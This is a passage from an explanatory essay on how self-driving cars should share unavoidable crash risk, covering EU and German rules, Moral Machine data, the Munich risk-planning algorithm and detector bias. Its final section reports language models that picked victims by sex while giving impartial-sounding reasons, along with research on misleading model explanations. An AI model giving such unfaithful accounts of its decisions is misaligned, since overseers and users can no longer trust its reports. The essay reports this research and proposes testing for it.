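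A ban on weighting is also easiest to enforce when somebody has written the weights down. In October 2026 Japan raised a related problem at a UN working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In some newer cars, a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to deciding how to drive, and outsiders can see little of how it makes decisions. Such a model might learn to keep further away from children than from adults, although no programmer chose that. It is unclear whether this would count as the manufacturer providing for a weighting by age.

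### Where the rules and the Moral Machine disagree

Of the nine preferences that the Moral Machine measured, the German and EU rules require one and forbid four.

| Preference of Moral Machine visitors | Position under German and EU rules |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Required |
| More people over fewer | Not settled |
| Younger over older | Forbidden |
| Crossing legally over illegally | Probably allowed |
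| Higher status over lower | Forbidden |
| Fit over large | Forbidden |
| Female over male | Forbidden |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Not forbidden, though the reverse is |
| Staying on course over swerving | No general rule |

Public opinion conflicts with the rules less than it appears to on sex, status and fitness, since most people drop those preferences when a survey lets them treat everyone alike. The main conflict is over age, because many people still want the car to save the child even then.

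Awad and colleagues discussed the German rules when they published the Moral Machine results in 2018. They noted that the public agrees with rule 7 and would also strongly support saving the larger number, which rule 9 seems to leave open. They said that policymakers need not follow the public on age, but that a government that gives children no special protection should be ready to explain why, and to face a strong backlash when a self-driving car kills children in such a crash.

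On this view, politicians should know what the public thinks but not be bound by it. The warning about a backlash is plausible. But in the experiments on outrage, people were also angry at cars programmed to kill the old, so the data show no option that would let a government avoid public anger.

### Can a survey give moral permission?

The philosopher John Harris, who once defended the fair innings argument, attacks the whole project in "The Immoral Machine" (2020). He reconstructs its reasoning in four steps:

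1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen in a crash.
2. Claim popular acceptance for those preferences, and assure buyers and manufacturers that the cars contain the best solutions.
3. Presume that the public's agreement gives moral permission to act on them.
4. Conclude that one may programme cars to spare some people outside them and condemn others.

Harris thinks the argument fails at every step. The third step is the easiest to reject. A majority's preference doesn't make it permissible to kill a homeless man rather than an executive, and the homeless man hasn't agreed to it. Constitutional rights exist partly for this situation, because a right that a poll could cancel would do little to protect people the majority ranks low.

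This criticism is somewhat unfair to Awad and colleagues, who deny that policymakers should simply adopt the results. They come closer to the second step, because a manufacturer could easily turn their concern about offending the public into a sales argument.

Harris's objection also doesn't show that public opinion is irrelevant. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a car should draw lots or save the larger group, and someone has to choose a rule for everybody. Between two defensible rules, it seems better to pick the one more people can accept than the one a ministry or manufacturer happens to prefer.

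### Using public opinion selectively

Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a middle course in 2021, which they call "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". In reflective equilibrium, philosophers compare their judgements about cases with general principles and revise either until the two fit. In the policy version, surveys supply some of the judgements, and policymakers look for a position that fits public attitudes, people's behaviour and the competing ethical theories. Savulescu and colleagues would give public attitudes much more weight where there is reasonable moral disagreement than where there is ethical consensus.

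The preference for executives over homeless people would soon be ruled out, because it conflicts with the principle of equal worth. The preference for saving more people is easier to defend, because utilitarians and many of their opponents support it and it remains popular when the question changes. Public opinion could therefore reasonably help settle the question that the German parliament left open.

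The method gives a less definite answer on age because the moral arguments and the public are both divided. Although a legislature couldn't honestly claim that everyone agrees with the present ban, it could reasonably keep it because a simple rule is easier to enforce and avoids implying that old people come second.

The method relies on officials to decide which disagreements are reasonable. An official who already rejects ranking by age may see a consensus against it, while another sees an open question. The method makes officials give reasons for setting aside a public preference, but it can't guarantee that they apply the same standard to preferences they like.

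Officials would also have to decide whose opinion to consult. An EU approval is valid in every member state, but the Moral Machine experiment put France in its Southern cluster and Germany in its Western one. A car that followed national opinion would therefore need different programming in the two countries.

The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) does not prescribe an answer to every dilemma and, according to Kirchmair, stresses the need to involve the public. That can mean more than counting answers to an online survey. A citizens' panel could hear from pedestrians and older people, discuss the reasons for each rule, and consider whether it would still accept the rule without knowing who would be in the car and who would be in front of it.

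## How could a car be programmed to share out unavoidable risk?

A car that is barred from weighing lives by age or sex still needs a way to choose its path. It could estimate, for each possible path, how likely it is to hit each person and how badly it would hurt them, and then follow a rule for sharing out that risk. Engineers in Munich have written software that works this way without using any personal characteristics. Such a car may still protect some people less than others, because of the rule it follows or because its sensors miss some people more often. Many critics doubt that a car will ever have to choose between victims.

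### Will a car ever have to choose?

David Twohig, who has worked for the American robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), from the French motoring site Caradisiac, summarises his view as being that a self-driving car could not, in theory, face an accident it can't prevent. The site adds a sceptical "Really?".

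The doubt is justified, because even perfect software can't stop a car on the spot. At 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second, a car that brakes hard on a dry road loses about 8 metres a second of speed every second. If it reacts instantly, it stops in:

13.9² / (2 × 8) = about 12 metres

The car will hit anyone who steps out ten metres ahead, although by then it will have slowed to about 21 kilometres an hour.

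Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, criticise the comparison with trolleys but agree that some collisions are unavoidable. They describe a truck that suddenly veers towards a self-driving car with five people inside. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. They think it would be irresponsible not to programme cars for such cases, but they reject the idea that the trolley literature is the best guide to the programming. The people who programme a car plan in advance as a group, have only probabilities to go on and must consider who will be legally responsible, whereas a bystander at a switch makes a sudden choice alone, knows exactly what will happen and need not think about legal responsibility.

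For an unavoidable collision to be a dilemma, the car also needs a second path that endangers somebody else, and enough control to take it. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) reports that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts these conditions often occur together. He argues that a car going fast enough to face a deadly dilemma is unlikely to have the control to choose, while one going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face such a dilemma.

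The physics of tyres makes swerving less attractive still. A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which it must divide between slowing the car and turning it. Roughly:

(share used for braking)² + (share used for turning)² ≤ 1

A car that uses 60 per cent of its grip to swerve has at most 80 per cent left for braking. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response to a trolley-style dilemma, based on vehicle dynamics and how little a car can know in the time it has.

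A rule of always braking in a straight line seems too strong. Physics can show how much speed a car would lose on each path, but not how to compare a moderate risk to ten people straight ahead with a higher risk to one person at the side. Braking can also shift risk to others, such as a motorcyclist close behind. Still, few alternatives are better as a default for a car that knows very little. There is also a moral argument for straight-line braking. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, holds that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. Lawlor thinks this follows from how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road, and that it holds even for people who would divert the trolley in the switch case.

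### What the crash record shows

Compared with human drivers on the same roads, Waymo's cars were involved in 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, injured 93 per cent fewer pedestrians and had 84 per cent fewer crashes with cyclists, according to the company's own figures for more than 220 million miles of driving. Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, cites these figures in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* and says that analyses in peer-reviewed journals have reached similar conclusions.

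Driverless cars' record is too short to show much about choices between lives. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives the American death rate in 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, 220 million miles of ordinary driving would result in only two or three deaths. Crashes in which a car has to choose between two possible victims must be much rarer than fatal crashes, so it is unsurprising that no examples are known.

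The question would remain even if such cases were rare. Defant cites an early estimate of 36,640 road deaths in the United States in 2025. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver and cut deaths by the same 94 per cent, which nobody has shown they would do, about 2,200 people would still die each year. In most of those crashes, the car would have no choice between victims, but its speed and the room it left for others beforehand would have affected who was in danger.

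Programming a car to stop whenever it is unsure causes problems too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and these came in faster than the staff could answer them. Several cars stood at dark junctions with their hazard lights on while human drivers cut around them. None of the cars crashed and nobody was hurt, as Slotkin points out, but a car stopped in a junction still obstructs other people.

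### Can an unrealistic case still teach anything?

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez say that arguments based on trolley cases are "too contrived to be of practical use" and should not inform engineering or policy. In a later paper, *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021), De Freitas and other colleagues consider instead how to test a car for the common sense that examiners presume in a human who has passed a driving test. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of surveys on the subject, likewise concludes that dilemmas with minute details about the victims shouldn't directly influence policy.

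In reply, Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that no car will ever meet a trolley case, but argues that a simplified case can still show which facts make an act right or wrong, and that those facts also occur in messier situations. Similarly, physicists use the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles take up no space. Real gas particles do take up space, but the law describes well enough how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in real gases.

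Keeling applies this to a remark by De Freitas and his co-authors that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let the crash happen, or it could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid away from the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling presumes that it is permissible for the car to brake, and concludes that there is a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. The argument is a little unfair to De Freitas and his co-authors, since a main goal need not be the only one. But it gives engineers a reason not to assume that programming a car to "minimise total harm" settles the ethics.

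Critics also say that trolley cases are about certain outcomes, while driving is about risk. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. A car doesn't know which of several possible situations it is in, for example whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. For each action, it can multiply the moral value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total:

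expected value = (probability₁ × value₁) + (probability₂ × value₂) + …

Trolley cases, on his account, help to settle the values. Without them, the probabilities have nothing to multiply.

This seems right about outcomes but may leave out how the chances are distributed. One person dies whether a car picks between two pedestrians by where they were born or by tossing a coin, so anyone who prefers the coin cares about the chances each had beforehand. Keeling defines an outcome broadly enough to cover this, so "died after a fair draw" could count as a different outcome from "died because the car picked him". Somebody then has to work out how much fair chances matter, and trolley cases with certain outcomes give little help with that.

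The critics' strongest objections are about engineering. Some philosophers have turned trolley cases into instructions for a car. Derek Leben's algorithm, for instance, compares everyone's probability of survival under each action and chooses the action that gives the person least likely to survive the best chance. Keeling accepts that cars won't know these probabilities so precisely, and that engineers now rely heavily on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. He thinks philosophers should explain what makes a car's action right and leave engineers, working with others, to decide how the car will choose that action. Utilitarians draw a similar distinction when they say that the best act is the one that does the most good, but that people may do more good by cultivating kindness than by calculating.

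### Planning by risk

Most sides of this dispute accept that a car has to act on probabilities. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes its decisions as falling where several probability distributions overlap, rather than as a single black-and-white choice. Many writers have therefore moved from asking who should die to asking how much risk each person should bear. That question arises on every journey. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room when overtaking reduces the cyclist's risk but raises its passenger's, because it moves closer to oncoming traffic. Krügel, who works on this "continuous trolley problem", objects that dilemmas with known outcomes still dominate the debate, although traffic always involves risk.

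Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the idea into working code. At every moment, their software goes through four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates the risk to each road user on each path.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of acceptability and keeps only those on the highest level available.
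3. It gives each remaining path a cost, which depends on the risks, the passenger's comfort and how quickly the car would make progress.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost, then starts again.

Risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do:

risk = p × H

A neural network predicts where other road users will go, with a margin of uncertainty around each prediction, and the software calculates p from that. Harm, H, runs from 0 for a collision that hurts nobody to 1 for the worst possible injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is:

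Δv = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a car of 1,600 kilograms hits a standing pedestrian of 80 kilograms at 10 metres a second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres a second and the car's by only 0.5. The software converts Δv into harm with curves fitted to American crash records, one for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The curves give the probability of a serious injury, and the part of the vehicle that takes the impact also counts.

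The estimate doesn't use age or sex, so the software complies with the German and EU bans on weighting by personal characteristics. This makes the estimate somewhat less accurate, because the software will tend to underestimate the danger to frail people even though it counts everyone's estimated risk equally.

### The five principles

Geisslinger and colleagues think no single principle distributes risk fairly, so they combine five.

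Under a **maximum acceptable risk** rule, the car rejects any path whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. If every path exceeds the limit, the software chooses among them by risk alone, ignoring comfort and speed.

**Least total risk** is the utilitarian part. The software adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of people. This part would accept a very high risk for one person if that lowered the total.

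**Equality.** To prevent that, the software also calculates the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, and prefers paths where it is small. Equality would be a strange guide on its own, because it would favour a path that gave two people risks of 0.08 each over one that gave them 0.08 and 0.01, although nobody would be better off.

**Protecting the worst-off.** Under this principle, the software finds the greatest harm anyone might suffer on each path, however unlikely, and ranks paths higher when that harm is smaller. A remote chance of death would then count as much as a likely one, so the software can shrink the harm by raising it to a power. For example, a harm of 0.8 raised to the power of 3 is about 0.51.

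**Responsibility.** The software gives less weight to the risk to people who helped to create the danger. It works out the area that each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule, and anyone who would be hit outside their area bears some responsibility. Drivers of heavy vehicles always bear a little, because of the danger they bring to the road. The weight never falls to zero, so that protecting a careless person always counts for something.

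The last four principles go into one formula:

J = w_B × (average risk) + w_E × (average gap) + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × (discount for responsibility)

Someone has to choose each weight w. The discount must be divided by the number of road users, as the average risk is, but the preprint's formula omits this step. Without it, a cyclist with a discount of 0.6 in a two-person crash would contribute 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 times their risk to the cost function. Endangering the cyclist would then lower the total, which the designers say they want to avoid.

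### One cyclist and one passenger

A made-up example shows how much the choice of principle matters. A car has two paths. Path A keeps the passenger safe but passes close to a cyclist, while path B gives the cyclist more room but risks hitting a barrier.

| | Path A | Path B | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.08 | 0.04 | |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.01 | 0.06 | |
| Total risk | 0.09 | 0.10 | A |
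| Gap between the two risks | 0.07 | 0.02 | B |
| Highest risk to either person | 0.08 | 0.06 | B |

A car programmed to minimise total risk takes path A, while one programmed to protect whoever is at greatest risk, or to make the risks equal, takes path B. All three rules are impartial, but they don't all put the same people in more danger.

The Munich software's version of "protecting the worst-off" gives a third answer, because it compares the severity of possible harms without regard to their probability. Suppose a collision would do the cyclist a harm of 0.8 on either path, with a probability of 10 per cent on A and 5 per cent on B. If the passenger would suffer less than 0.8, the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, so the principle favours neither.

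With equal weights for all the principles, path A scores 0.045 + 0.07 = 0.115 and path B scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, leaving out the harm term, which is the same for both. The car takes path B because its score is lower. It would take path A only if total risk had more than ten times the weight of equality. The car would still take path B if the cyclist had ridden through a red light and the software discounted their risk by half. A would then score 0.095 and B 0.06, because the discount affects the total but not the gap.

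Now suppose a car minimises total risk but gives the cyclist extra weight, w. The two paths are equally good when:

0.08w + 0.01 = 0.04w + 0.06

0.04w = 0.05

w = 1.25

Any weight above 1.25 moves the car from path A to path B. A programmer who wanted children to count double would not need a car that was sure it had seen a child. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the cyclist is a child, the average weight is already:

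(0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × 1) = 1.25

At any higher probability, the car changes its path because of how old someone might be. A real car with such a rule would often act on a guess, and might put its passenger in more danger to protect a short adult it had mistaken for a child.

The EU ban rules out a double weight for children. A weight of 1.3 for every cyclist would lead the car to take the same path without breaking the ban, since riding a bicycle isn't a personal characteristic in the ordinary sense and the regulation calls for attention to vulnerable road users. The car's path can therefore depend on a few numbers that the public will never see unless the law requires manufacturers to publish them. Geisslinger and colleagues don't set these numbers and say that society should agree on them.

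### What happened in simulation

The Munich team ran its planner in 2,000 simulated traffic situations, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The team compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. The team's planner weighted its principles equally but left out responsibility, because the other simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

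The team compared the 100 highest risks that each planner produced. Pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. Some risk moved to the passenger, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the passenger's rose.

That result suggests that fairness need not put passengers at much greater risk, but it partly reflects the design of the test. The ethical planner chose its paths using the same risk estimates that the team then used to judge it. Harm in the simulated collisions is a more independent test, and by that measure the two planners did about equally well for other road users as a group. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear difference to the small number of accidents and to unavoidable errors in the risk model.

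The university announced that it would next try the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023). A real street would be a harder test because pedestrians react to what a car does, and some might learn that they can step out in front of one that always yields.

### People the car does not see

A car can only share out risk among the people it has detected. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that the pedestrian detectors they tested missed children more often than adults. Such a gap can put children in more danger even if nobody intends the car to give their safety less weight.

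The earlier example shows how. Suppose the car follows the rule of protecting whoever is at greatest risk, so that it takes path B and exposes the cyclist to a risk of 0.04. If it fails to detect the cyclist, it sees only the passenger, whose risk is 0.01 on path A and 0.06 on path B. It takes path A and exposes the cyclist to 0.08. Now imagine a detector that misses one adult in ten and three children in ten:

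average risk to an adult cyclist = (0.9 × 0.04) + (0.1 × 0.08) = 0.044

average risk to a child cyclist = (0.7 × 0.04) + (0.3 × 0.08) = 0.052

The child's risk is 18 per cent higher, although the rule treats both alike. A rule that gave children extra weight wouldn't help the children the car had failed to detect.

A gap in detection on a photograph test won't necessarily produce an equal gap on the road. A moving car takes many pictures a second, and may also have radar or laser sensors, so it can detect someone it missed a moment earlier. But the delay still matters, because at 50 kilometres an hour a car travels seven metres in half a second, more than half the distance it needs to stop.

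The estimate of harm can also be biased. The crash records behind the Munich model describe mostly ordinary collisions between human drivers. Geisslinger and colleagues had to correct one distortion by making the model treat impacts on the left and right of a car alike, so that it would not disadvantage front-seat passengers. They warn that any bias left in the model automatically affects the car's choices. An authority that checked only the weights in the formula would miss such bias.

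### Language models and the Moral Machine

Researchers have also begun to put Moral Machine dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and nobody programmes them with a ranking of victims. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave written versions of the dilemmas to 75 models or variants of models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Each answered either 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto calculated the nine AMCEs for every model and measured how far they lay from the human ones:

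D = √[(model₁ − human₁)² + … + (model₉ − human₉)²]

Larger models came closer to the human averages. The distance shrank by about 21 per cent with each tenfold increase in size (roughly a power law with an exponent of −0.10). Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the difference was largest among small models. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models, though Takemoto used outside estimates of size for some commercial models.

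Takemoto treats a smaller distance from the human averages as better moral judgement. This standard is questionable because those averages include a preference for saving executives over homeless people, which most people drop when they can treat both alike. A model that ignored sex, fitness and status would score worse than one that copied the public's forced choices, but only the model that ignored them would comply with the rules for cars in Germany and the EU.

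A model may also rank victims while giving an impartial reason. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which four men would die if the car continued and four women would die if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

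Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each version, so the switch may have been partly due to chance, although two models from different companies both made it. The example was also a bad one, picked from a larger and more favourable set of results. Across seven kinds of question, from heart disease to bank marketing, a model's explanations generally helped other models predict the explaining model's next answer. Between about 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong.

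Ng and Kasneci applied the dilemmas to robots that help people, rather than to cars. In one scenario, a robot can give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. In another, it can guide either three wheelchair users or one out of a burning hotel. They collected 57,600 decisions from four language models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The models often favoured the larger group so rigidly that differences between countries disappeared. The models also reflected national preferences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese.

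In all of these studies, the models answered written questions rather than steering a car, and the studies identify no real car in which such a model decides whom to hit. A driving system also receives camera images and other sensor data, not written descriptions of people's jobs. The results are therefore weak evidence about cars now on the road. But they do show that a system trained on human behaviour can pick up preferences that nobody chose, which is the worry Japan raised at the UN about cars run by a single AI model.

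The swap that exposed GPT-5.2 would also work on such a car. A tester could run a simulated crash twice, switching the positions of a child and an adult, and compare the car's paths. Repeating this many times would reveal unequal treatment whether it came from a weight in the code, a gap in the detector or something a neural network had learned, and the tester wouldn't need to rely on the system's own explanations.
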